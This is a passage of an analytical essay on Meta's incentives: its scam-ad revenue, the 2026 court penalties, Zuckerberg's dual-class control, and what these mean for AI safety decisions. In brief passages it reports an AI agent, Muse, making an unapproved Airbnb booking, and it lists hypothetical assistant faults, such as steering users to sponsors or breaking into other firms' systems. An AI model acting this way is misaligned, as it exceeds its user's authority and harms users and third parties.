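- C is the profit it loses when customers leave.
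- G is the profit it gains by going ahead, including the cost of the precautions it skips.

Suppose a company can earn $1 billion by skipping a precaution, but doing so brings a 50% chance of a $3 billion penalty. If the company had to pay at once, the expected penalty would be $1.5 billion, and taking the precaution would be more profitable. If it pays after eight years and discounts at 10% a year, the expected penalty is worth only $0.7 billion today. Taking the precaution is then more profitable only if skipping it would also lose the company more than $0.3 billion in business. A manager who expects to leave before the case reaches court may give the penalty even less weight.

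### Meta's own figures for scam advertising

Outsiders rarely see a company put numbers on these terms, but Meta did so for scam advertising in internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his article. Staff in finance, lobbying, engineering and safety wrote the documents between 2021 and 2025, according to the Gulf Times version, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

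Late in 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure, earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months. Meta considered fines certain but expected them to reach $1 billion at most. According to a document from November 2024, the revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The document also recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

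At $7 billion a year, Meta would take in $1 billion in 52 days. Removing these ads would cost Meta less than the full $7 billion a year, because it auctions its ad space and another bidder would usually buy it. But even if honest advertisers paid 80% as much, Meta would lose $1.4 billion a year, still more than the largest fine it expected.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. The company banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other likely scammers more for their ads, which discouraged some of them and earned Meta more from the rest.

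Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the papers gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He denied that Meta acted only when forced, and said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. International Business Times UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that Meta later said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025 and wanted verified advertisers to supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026.

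The papers lend some support to Stone's point about the limit. Meta aimed to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams and other prohibited ads from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop is almost 19 times the supposed limit of 0.15%, so Meta must have been prepared to give up more than the limit unless replacement ads covered nearly all the loss.

Events in China are harder to reconcile with Stone's account. In a second article, Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that a special team had cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue in the second half of 2024. Ten percent of that year's $18.4 billion is about $1.8 billion. Meta then disbanded the team after "follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.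 Reuters could not learn exactly what Zuckerberg had said, so the document does not prove that he ordered the pullback.

A company can also lower the chance of a penalty without reducing the harm by the same amount. Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), another Reuters report, describes how Meta responded when it feared that Japan would make it verify all advertisers. Staff learned which search terms people in Japan used to find scams in Meta's public library of ads, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. This removed real scams but made the rest "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta added the method to a playbook for other countries. Techzine's *Meta didn't do all it could to fend off scam ads* reports that Meta's analyses had found that universal verification would greatly reduce scams but cost billions.

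All of this concerns advertisements, not AI models. Meta earns money from showing a scammer's ad but not from Muse disobeying its user, so it has less to gain from tolerating that kind of fault. The papers therefore can't show how Meta weighs the risks of an assistant. They are still good evidence that staff compared expected fines with revenue and that those fines were too small to justify a crackdown. The episode in Japan may be the most relevant to AI, because AI developers run most of their own safety tests and choose which results to publish.

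### Penalties that arrive years later

The estimate of $1 billion in fines predates a series of court defeats in 2026. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and awarded $6 million to a woman known as Kaley, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Kaley, who was 20, had started using Instagram at 11, according to KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies have appealed. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, and a judge added $567 million in August.

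Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and had hidden the risks. Meta denied this and admitted no wrongdoing. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that Meta will pay $12.7 billion over ten years, and a further $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube reach comparable agreements. Published totals vary with the claims they include, and Meta puts the maximum at about $18.59 billion.

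Spreading the payments over ten years lowers their present value. At a 5% discount rate, ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today. That is close to the $9.89 billion that Meta charged against its third-quarter results, though the match may be a coincidence. The charge reduced the quarter's operating profit by 43%.

The largest penalty came in a privacy case on 21 October, when Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about who controlled their data, according to WSVN's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The case arose from the use of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to target voters in the 2016 American election. A jury had found more than 43 million violations, and the legal maximum of $5,000 for each would have come to over $219 billion. Meta had asked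 for a cap of $3.45 billion, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026), and it is confident of winning its appeal.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $200.97 billion, which gives a sense of scale:

| Case | Lawsuit filed | Most that Meta would pay | Time to take in that much in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | 2023 | $4.2 million | 11 minutes |
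| New Mexico, child safety | 2023 | $942 million | 41 hours |
| 52 attorneys general | 2023 (main case) | $18.59 billion | 34 days |
| New Mexico, privacy | 2021 | $25 billion | 45 days |

Together these come to about $44.5 billion, or 22% of one year's revenue. But the conduct lasted much longer than a year. Lawyers in the privacy case cited an article that Zuckerberg wrote in 2010, and Meta's annual reports show revenue of roughly $1 trillion between 2016 and 2025. The penalties are about 4.4% of that. The conduct would therefore have been profitable if it raised Meta's revenue over the decade by clearly more than 4.4%, but outsiders cannot measure whether it did.

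The privacy penalty would have looked small in advance because it was distant and uncertain. Discounted at 8% a year, $25 billion in 2026 was worth $11.6 billion in 2016. A manager who then put the chance of such a penalty at 5% would have valued the risk at about $0.6 billion. A low estimate would have been understandable, since other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for $459.2 million in total. New Mexico, which went to trial alone, won over 50 times as much.

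Managers deciding about AI in 2026 have more reason to worry than their predecessors did, which helps Zuckerberg's argument. European law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for failing to control scam ads. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $12 billion, a dozen times the largest fine in the company's internal estimate. But the European Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and had reached only a preliminary finding against Meta by December 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). Investors did not seem alarmed by the New Mexico ruling either, since Meta's shares traded 2% higher after the announcement.

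The August agreement is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's claim that companies need no coordination. Meta accepted a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, falling to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, according to KNKX's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said that success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". Less than three weeks later, Zuckerberg praised Meta for delaying Muse without asking rivals to do the same. A company that limits its own product can lose users to rivals that don't, and Meta's lawyers evidently took that risk seriously when it came to teenagers' time on Instagram.

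The payments do not remove the incentive to seek that time. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, objected in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta still sells young people's attention to advertisers.

### Which AI harms the argument covers

Zuckerberg's argument works best when a customer suffers the harm, notices it and knows which company to blame.

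| Harm | Who suffers | Can they see and trace it? | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent books a trip without permission | The customer | Yes | Strong |
| An assistant steers people towards a sponsor | The customer | Rarely | Weak |
| An agent breaks into another firm's systems | A third party | Often, after an investigation | Moderate, mainly through lawsuits |
| A criminal uses a model to write scams | Many third parties | They see the scam, seldom the model | Weak |
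| A model helps someone start an epidemic | Almost everyone | Perhaps | Limited by what the company can pay |

Muse's unapproved Airbnb booking is the kind of fault that drives customers away, because it costs a particular person money and that person knows which agent did it. Public exposure can also push a company to act, as when Reuters asked Meta about rules that let its chatbots flirt with children and Meta removed those rules.

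An agent can be perfectly aligned with its user and still be dangerous to everyone else. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers will prefer a model that obeys, so a company competing for that customer gains an advantage by offering a less safe product. Only liability, the second of Zuckerberg's reasons, protects the hospital, and it requires a court to connect the damage to a particular model. Making that connection is especially difficult with open weights, because an attacker can run a modified copy on a private computer and leave the developer no record of its use.

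The Los Angeles verdict could make some AI cases easier to bring. American law largely shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers challenged the apps' design instead. An assistant's memory, tone and tendency to prolong conversations are also design choices, and its words come from the company's own system. In the New Mexico child-safety case, the judge's order already includes restrictions on AI chatbots, according to Outlook India.

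Very large harms fail the test for a different reason. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion a year. Meta was worth about $1.8 trillion in October 2026, so even if a court took the whole company, Meta's expected loss would be $1.8 billion a year. If a precaution that removed the risk cost $3 billion a year, society would gain $7 billion a year from it, but Meta would save money by going without. The law professor Steven Shavell analysed this limit on liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The limit is lower for smaller AI companies, which have less to lose.

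Companies may also misjudge rare harms, even when they could pay for the damage. A manager who skips a precaution against a one in 1,000 risk will probably see nothing go wrong for years, and may conclude that the precaution was unnecessary. Companies learn much more about what carelessness costs from repeated small accidents.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Meta's papers contain some evidence that advertisers' complaints can change priorities. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset advertisers and public figures and reduce revenue. Meta did less for people who lost money to other scams, which it classed as a "low severity" problem. By the first half of 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about brand rights.

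Advertisers did not abandon Meta after Reuters published the papers. Its revenue and average ad price were both still rising almost a year later. Some advertisers may have left or complained privately, but others clearly replaced them. A brand that boycotts Facebook loses sales there and leaves more space for competitors, so a boycott has to be very broad before Meta notices it.

Advertisers did leave X. The company, then called Twitter, earned $4.51 billion from advertising in 2021, an average of about $1.1 billion a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned about a third of that quarterly average. Many brands stopped advertising after Musk bought the company in October 2022 and loosened its content rules, although his public quarrels with advertisers and changes in X's audience probably contributed too. Advertisers have a direct reason to care about what X publishes, because their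 ads appear next to content that can embarrass them, but they have much less reason to care whether Grok would help with a cyberattack.

There is little direct evidence that businesses pay more for models with fewer hidden dangers, though they may have more reason to care about safety, because an agent that leaks a client's files can expose them to lawsuits. Microsoft's slow introduction of Grok 4 is consistent with such concern, but it followed a public scandal. Rising sales of a safer model would prove little, since the model may also write better code. It would be more informative to compare similar models at similar prices and see whether customers switched after one did badly in a published safety test.

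Customers also need to know which safety claims to believe. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly promoted the "Take a Break" feature, but an internal document at the Oakland trial showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). The August agreement gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and lets the states act directly against misleading statements about its safety features. The agreement's design changes apply to Facebook and Instagram, but someone deciding whether to trust Muse with a bank account still has to rely mostly on Meta's own description of its testing.

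## How dual-class shares keep founders in control

Shareholders who think a company is careless or spends too much can usually replace its directors, who can then replace its managers. Meta's independent shareholders cannot, because Mark Zuckerberg has more votes than all of them combined. In 2026 Meta's need for outside money to pay for AI began to threaten his majority, and his dispute with the board over how to protect it is documented in detail in public records.

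### How 13.4% of the shares carries 60.6% of the votes

Meta's Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares. According to CNA, he had about 341.2 million Class B shares and 1.2 million Class A shares on 1 October 2026, which gave him 13.4% of the company and 60.6% of its votes.

- His votes: 341.2 million × 10 + 1.2 million = 3.413 billion.
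- All votes: 3.413 billion ÷ 0.606 = 5.632 billion.

The figures in Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), an information statement for shareholders, agree with this total. Zuckerberg's holding companies owned 315,826,951 Class B shares, which carried 56.1% of the votes. This implies 5.630 billion votes in all.

Meta could end Zuckerberg's voting majority by issuing Class A shares. He holds 3.413 billion votes, so the total would have to rise to 6.826 billion to bring him down to 50%, which would take about 1.2 billion new shares. At $655 a share, roughly the price after the October results, they would raise about $780 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, cites a figure of about $700 billion from Meta's filing, which implies a share price closer to $590.

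Zuckerberg could also lose his majority by selling. Each Class B share converts into one Class A share if the holder chooses, or upon certain transfers, according to a copy of one of his share-dealing reports published by OPI Insider (2025). A sale on the stock market therefore costs him ten votes and gives the buyer one, so the total falls by nine. If he sells x million Class B shares, he reaches 50% when:

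3,413 − 10x = ½ × (5,632 − 9x), so x ≈ 109

That is about a third of his Class B shares, worth $71 billion at $655 each.

| Event | His votes | All votes | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on 1 October 2026 | 3.41bn | 5.63bn | 60.6% |
| Meta raises $300bn by selling Class A shares at $655 | 3.41bn | 6.09bn | 56.0% |
| Meta issues 1.19bn Class A shares | 3.41bn | 6.83bn | 50.0% |
| He sells 109m Class B shares | 2.33bn | 4.65bn | 50.0% |
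| Meta issues any number of non-voting shares | 3.41bn | 5.63bn | 60.6% |

Even with less than half of Meta's voting power, Zuckerberg would win most shareholder votes, because many small shareholders do not take part. Meta (2026) counted 1.758 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares at its annual meeting in May. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they had 66% of the votes represented there. At the same turnout, Zuckerberg could outvote everyone else with about 44% of all votes. But he could no longer change Meta's charter alone, because that requires a majority of all votes.

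### How AI spending put the majority at risk

For years Meta offset the shares it issued to staff by buying back others. When a company buys back and cancels Class A shares, the total number of votes falls and the founder's percentage rises. Gerut reports that buybacks helped lift Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has made none for four quarters, because it wants the cash for AI infrastructure. It still recorded $21 billion of share-based pay in the first nine months of 2026.

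AI spending also created a need for new equity. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, reports that management forecasts shown to the board in May projected that Meta would raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. Meta was wary of borrowing so much, and the committee of directors handling the matter also wanted to act "before competitors saturate various funding options". It named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as competitors. The committee acknowledged that Meta had enough money for its current needs.

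Together, these pressures could have cost Zuckerberg his majority within a decade, though none would have done so quickly alone. If Meta raised $300 billion from Class A shares and also issued $28 billion of them a year to staff for eight years, all at $655 a share, his voting power would fall to about 53%. He could then sell only 36 million Class B shares, worth about $24 billion, before losing his majority, and he has promised to give away nearly all his shares during his lifetime.

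### Eight months of negotiation

Meta's management and board concluded late in 2025 that the company needed outside capital. One proposal was to issue a new class of non-voting shares, called Class C. According to Mint, Zuckerberg liked the idea in principle but did not want his future share sales to weaken his control. The directors objected that letting him sell shares without losing any control would be unfair to other shareholders.

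A special committee of three directors negotiated with Zuckerberg: Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director; Charles Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, the chief executive of DoorDash. Xu disclosed that he was a personal friend of Zuckerberg but said this would not affect his judgement. Rijo counts 33 committee meetings over eight months.

The committee asked for sunset clauses that would have converted Zuckerberg's Class B shares into ordinary Class A shares if he died, became disabled, left Meta or greatly reduced his stake. He would have kept control as long as he ran the company and held a large investment in it. These terms were milder than a 2026 shareholder proposal, described in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, to phase out the extra votes within about seven years. Zuckerberg refused any sunset clause and told the committee he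 would not support a large equity sale that reduced his voting power.

The directors could have sold Class A shares despite his refusal, because a Delaware company's board can normally sell shares that the charter already authorises without asking shareholders. But he elects every director, and he would probably have soon replaced a board that defied him.

During the summer Zuckerberg's representatives repeatedly suggested a large share-based pay package instead, similar to those Musk has at Tesla and SpaceX. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year. Proposition 40, a ballot measure, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires. In July Zuckerberg warned Kimmitt that the tax could force him to sell Class B shares and leave him with less than 53% of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California*. Within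 weeks his lawyer wrote to the committee that Zuckerberg was considering leaving the state.

By early September the talks had almost broken down. The three directors discussed what they could do if Zuckerberg would not compromise, including "resignation from the board". He then told a larger group of directors at a dinner that he planned to list his Palo Alto house for sale in four days. The directors sped up the talks, and the two sides had settled most of the terms by mid-September.

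### How strong the tax argument was

If the usual estimate of Zuckerberg's tax bill is right, he could have paid it without losing his majority. The Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* puts the bill at roughly $12 billion. Selling $12 billion of Class B shares at $655 each would have left him with about 59% of the votes. If he had sold 50% more shares to cover tax on the sale, he would still have had more than 58%.

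He would have had to sell about 82 million shares, for $54 billion, to fall to 53%. He may have been adding the tax to sales he already planned for philanthropy. Some critics also read Proposition 40 as taxing founders on their share of the votes instead of their share of the stock. That would have made his bill about $51 billion, close to the $54 billion in sales needed to reach 53%, but the match could be a coincidence.

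The threat to move is harder to explain as a way to avoid the tax, because Proposition 40 applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and a move in September would have come too late. Moving might still have protected him from later taxes or helped him challenge this one in court.

The directors had their own reason to take the threat seriously. Méndez (2026) reports in *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* that they considered it "critically important" that Zuckerberg lead Meta from its headquarters. They recalled difficulties during the Covid-19 pandemic, when he had been away from the management team, and noted how closely he now works with Meta's AI laboratory. They may well be right that Meta needs him there, but this also meant that he could bargain with his presence, which the company could not easily replace.

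### What the Founder Alignment Agreement allows

Under the October plan, shareholders would receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own, much like a two-for-one split. Zuckerberg would receive about 342.4 million Class C shares. A separate contract between him and Meta, the Founder Alignment Agreement, limits when he can sell them.

He can sell 20% of his Class C shares immediately. Class C would make up about half the value of everyone's holding, so these shares are 10% of his economic stake, worth about $22 billion at October's price. The other 80% are "stapled" to his voting shares. For each stapled share he sells, he must also sell one voting share or convert one Class B share into Class A, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). If he breaks this rule and does not correct it in time, the required number of his Class B shares are treated as converted under the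 agreement.

For every quarter in which Zuckerberg works full-time as an executive or as executive chair of the board, Meta lets him sell another 2.5% of his original Class C shares without losing votes. After 32 such quarters, or eight years, he can sell all of them on those terms. If he did and nothing else had changed, he would own 6.7% of Meta's shares and still have 60.6% of the votes. If Meta had also raised $300 billion by selling Class C shares at half of $655 each, his stake would be about 5.7%.

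Meta can also pay further Class C dividends if its share price reaches targets it calls "extraordinary". These dividends would weaken the restriction on Zuckerberg, because he must give up fewer voting shares for each Class C share he sells when he holds more stapled shares than voting shares. For instance, if he held 400 million stapled shares and 200 million voting shares, he would give up one voting share for every two Class C shares he sold.

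In return, Zuckerberg promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he remains in full-time leadership. Because he has great influence over where the headquarters is, the promise does more to keep him near Meta's managers than to keep him in California.

The agreement gives him a financial reason to stay, as the committee wanted, because the quarterly releases stop if he leaves. But he would forfeit no shares, and he would keep his ten-vote shares because the committee did not get its sunset clauses. A former chief executive with a small stake and no job at the company could one day outvote the other shareholders.

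Owning fewer shares would also change Zuckerberg's incentives. A bad decision that cuts Meta's value by $100 billion now costs him about $13.4 billion. If he held 6.7% of the shares, it would cost him half that, and he would have the same power to make the decision. He would still have far more to lose than most managers do. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that this gap between control and ownership tends to widen as founders sell, and that the case for leaving them in charge weakens as they age and their industries change. Defenders of dual-class shares usually argue that a secure founder can pursue plans that take many years to produce results. Investors who bought Meta's shares at their 2012 debut have done very well under Zuckerberg, but their returns cannot show how the company would have done with a sunset clause.

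### Approval in a day

The full board approved the plan on 19 October 2026. Zuckerberg's holding companies signed a written consent the next day, and Meta announced the plan on 21 October. Delaware law lets shareholders with enough votes approve a charter change in writing, without a meeting. Other shareholders therefore had no vote, and Meta told them they did not need to do anything.

The plan depended on the new Class C shares being available in January, but Meta did not wait until then to raise money. After announcing the plan, it launched an offering of $22.5 billion of Class A shares and about $12.5 billion of preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares in 2029. It sold the Class A shares through forward contracts, which allow it to deliver the shares and collect the money as late as November 2027. If all $35 billion became Class A shares at $655 each, Zuckerberg's share of the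 votes would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. Meta could avoid that drop by using Class C shares, once they exist, for the preferred stock and, in some circumstances, the forward contracts.

### The vote and the lawsuits

California's voters rejected Proposition 40 on 3 November by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Sergey Brin, another controlling founder, had openly opposed the measure, moving out of California and giving $102 million to a committee he had founded to defeat it. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from taxing people's financial assets unless voters change the law again, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

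The directors had agreed to the deal partly because of a tax that disappeared two weeks after they signed. None of the published terms makes Zuckerberg's right to sell conditional on the tax, so he would keep that right without owing the tax it was partly meant to cover. The directors may still have been right to agree, because they had to decide before the vote, when polls were close, and they also wanted a way to raise money.

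Shareholders began suing within a week of the announcement. Rutz (2026), in *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*, reports that union pension funds filed a proposed class action against Zuckerberg and the directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over how companies are run. There were ten suits by late November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*. The lead plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, and the Danish pension company PFA. Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg* reports their claim that the directors breached their duties under undue pressure from Zuckerberg.

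Meta wanted a full trial before the charter change took effect on 19 January 2027. The court refused on 4 November and scheduled a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Two weeks later Meta agreed, subject to the court's approval, not to issue Class C shares until after a trial, which will run from 19 to 23 April. The charter change could still take effect in January, creating the new class before any of its shares are issued.

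The delay also holds up a $60 billion programme of gradual Class C sales, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meta held $82 billion in September, so the delay should not affect its plans for 2026. It may matter more in 2027 if Meta spends as heavily as it intends and other companies take investors' money first. Zuckerberg would then have to choose between more debt, slower spending and some loss of voting power.

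### Google in 2012 and Facebook in 2016

The closest precedent is Google's dividend of non-voting Class C shares, which it announced in April 2012. Shareholders sued, and in a settlement the court approved in October 2013, Google agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded more than 1% below Class A on average during the first year. Google issued the shares in April 2014 and owed holders $522 million a year later, according to CNA.

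That payment shows that investors put a price on votes even when a founder's majority makes those votes useless. Meta hopes to keep the discount on Class C shares small by giving some to every shareholder at the start, so that they trade in large numbers. The discount matters more to Meta than it did to Google because Meta wants to raise so much money by selling Class C shares. If they traded 3% below Class A, each $100 billion raised would cost existing owners about $3 billion.

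Google's founders also accepted a stricter rule on their own sales. They had to give up a Class B share for each Class C share they sold unless the board waived the requirement, and the settlement made waivers harder. The rule had nothing like Zuckerberg's free 20% or his quarterly releases.

Meta, then called Facebook, proposed its own Class C shares in April 2016 because Zuckerberg wanted to fund his philanthropy without losing control. Shareholders sued, and their lawyers obtained messages in which Marc Andreessen advised Zuckerberg during the negotiation, even though Andreessen was on the committee that was supposed to bargain with him. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and said that its rising share price had made the plan unnecessary. It later paid $67.5 million towards the plaintiffs' legal costs.

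The 2026 committee seems to have bargained much harder, but it failed to secure one important condition. Facebook's 2016 plan would have converted Zuckerberg's Class B shares if he left the company's leadership. He would not accept that condition in 2026, even though the company needs the new shares far more than it did in 2016. The most likely reason is that the board now needed something from him too, while in 2016 he was asking it for a favour.

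### What still binds a controlling shareholder

Directors of a Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before making decisions, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put other interests first. Zuckerberg owes both duties as a director and chief executive. As a shareholder, he may generally vote as he likes, but courts look closely at deals that give a controlling shareholder something the other shareholders do not get.

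Until 2025, defendants in a lawsuit over such a deal had to meet a demanding test called entire fairness by proving that both the bargaining and the terms were fair. In a 2024 case about Match Group, a dating company, Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that defendants could avoid this test only if an independent committee and a majority of independent shareholders had both approved the deal.

Delaware changed its law in March 2025, less than two months after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was considering moving its legal home to another state. Approval by a committee or by independent shareholders is now enough on its own, unless the controlling shareholder is taking the company private. The law also presumes that a listed company's directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent, and only specific facts can overcome that presumption. Controlling shareholders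 no longer owe damages for carelessness, only for worse conduct such as disloyalty. The law now limits the internal records that shareholders can usually demand before suing, mainly to formal documents such as minutes, so informal messages like Andreessen's are harder to get at that stage.

Meta relied on a committee, but under the old rule it would also have needed the support of independent shareholders, who hold about 2.2 billion votes, to avoid the fairness test. Under the new rule, the plaintiffs have to discredit the committee. They could argue that Xu's friendship made him unsuitable, or that the directors had no real power to say no. The talk of resigning could help Meta, because it suggests that the directors were independent enough to fight, but it could also help the plaintiffs, because it suggests that the directors saw few other ways to resist a man who could remove them. If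 the plaintiffs do discredit the committee, Meta can still win by proving that the plan was fair.

Courts give directors much more freedom over ordinary business decisions. A shareholder who thinks Meta is spending too much on data centres, or launched Muse too early, has almost no chance of winning in court unless the decision involved disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to supervise a company, but they must show that the directors made no real attempt to monitor a serious risk or knowingly ignored warnings. According to The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025), a case against Meta's directors was the first of this kind to reach trial in Delaware.

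In that case, shareholders sought $8 billion and accused the directors of knowingly letting Facebook break a 2012 Federal Trade Commission privacy order. They also claimed that the board had approved a $5 billion settlement with the commission in 2019 partly to keep Zuckerberg from being named as a defendant. According to DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025), the two sides settled in July 2025, at the start of the trial's second day. Zuckerberg had not yet testified. CalSTRS was a lead plaintiff in this case too, according to the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). The defendants denied any wrongdoing, according to the *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

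The shareholders settled for $190 million, or 2.4% of what they had sought. They had sued on Meta's behalf, so the money goes to the company, and Zuckerberg benefits indirectly as its largest individual owner. A sum that size is unlikely to change how he runs Meta. Having to testify may worry him more, since both the 2017 case and this one ended shortly before he was due to do so.

An AI accident could lead to a similar suit if, for example, directors had ignored repeated reports that an agent was leaking customers' data. But the suit would come after the harm and would concern the damage to Meta. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, that the directors should also consider how the company's conduct affects its shareholders' other investments. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in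 that particular company. On that reasoning, directors would not breach their duties by approving a legal release that made money for Meta and harmed everyone else.

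## What founder control changes in decisions about AI

Unlike Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella at Microsoft and Andy Jassy at Amazon answer to boards that other shareholders could vote out. Whether Zuckerberg's greater freedom makes Meta's AI more or less safe depends on how he uses it and on what Meta's other shareholders would do if they had control.

### The argument over control

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend founders who insist on control. They argue that investors have difficulty judging long projects. When early results are poor, investors can't easily tell whether the founder is incompetent, lazy or unlucky. Even investors who know everything the founder knows may disagree about the future. If they have the votes, they may stop a good project too soon.

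Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford as an example. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. Investors in his second company replaced him and successfully produced the car he had designed, under the name Cadillac. Ford insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. The story explains why founders want control, but as Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge, Cadillac's success means that it doesn't prove founders right.

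Google's founders made the same case to shareholders when they proposed non-voting shares. They wrote that Android had taken more than three years to ship on its first phone and about three more to become widely used.

This defence covers only part of AI safety. Goshen and Hamdani define a founder's vision as a plan that the founder sincerely expects to earn above-market returns, which all shareholders would share in proportion to their holdings. Control also lets a founder give up profit to protect outsiders, but that falls outside this definition. In 2010, for example, Google stopped censoring its search results in China and lost most of its business there. Sergey Brin was a leading advocate of the decision inside the company.

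Goshen and Hamdani also prefer founders to own a large part of their companies rather than control them through dual-class shares. They think both structures give founders a lot of freedom to pursue a vision, but that dual-class shares expose investors to more mismanagement and self-dealing because the founder bears less of the cost. Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta, far less than the large stake they prefer.

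Bebchuk and Kastiel, who argue against permanent control, explain why founders rarely give up their extra votes voluntarily. Suppose that moving to one vote per share would raise Meta's value by 5%, or $90 billion at its October 2026 price. Zuckerberg's stake would gain about $12 billion and other shareholders' stakes about $78 billion. He would refuse if control were worth more than $12 billion to him, and that threshold falls as his stake shrinks. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore favour a sunset clause that lets independent shareholders vote on whether to extend the founder's extra votes after a fixed number of years.

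CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that enhances his own importance while exposing the company to too much risk. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether a founder's AI plans fit that description. A founder who built a social network at 20 may have no special insight into AI, or he may be one of the few people willing to commit to a new industry before it is profitable.

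### What studies of dual-class companies have measured

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) studied 503 American companies using data from 1995 to 2003. Insiders held 67% of the votes on average but were entitled to only 39% of the profits. The researchers tested whether companies with a higher ratio of insiders' voting share to their profit share made worse decisions.

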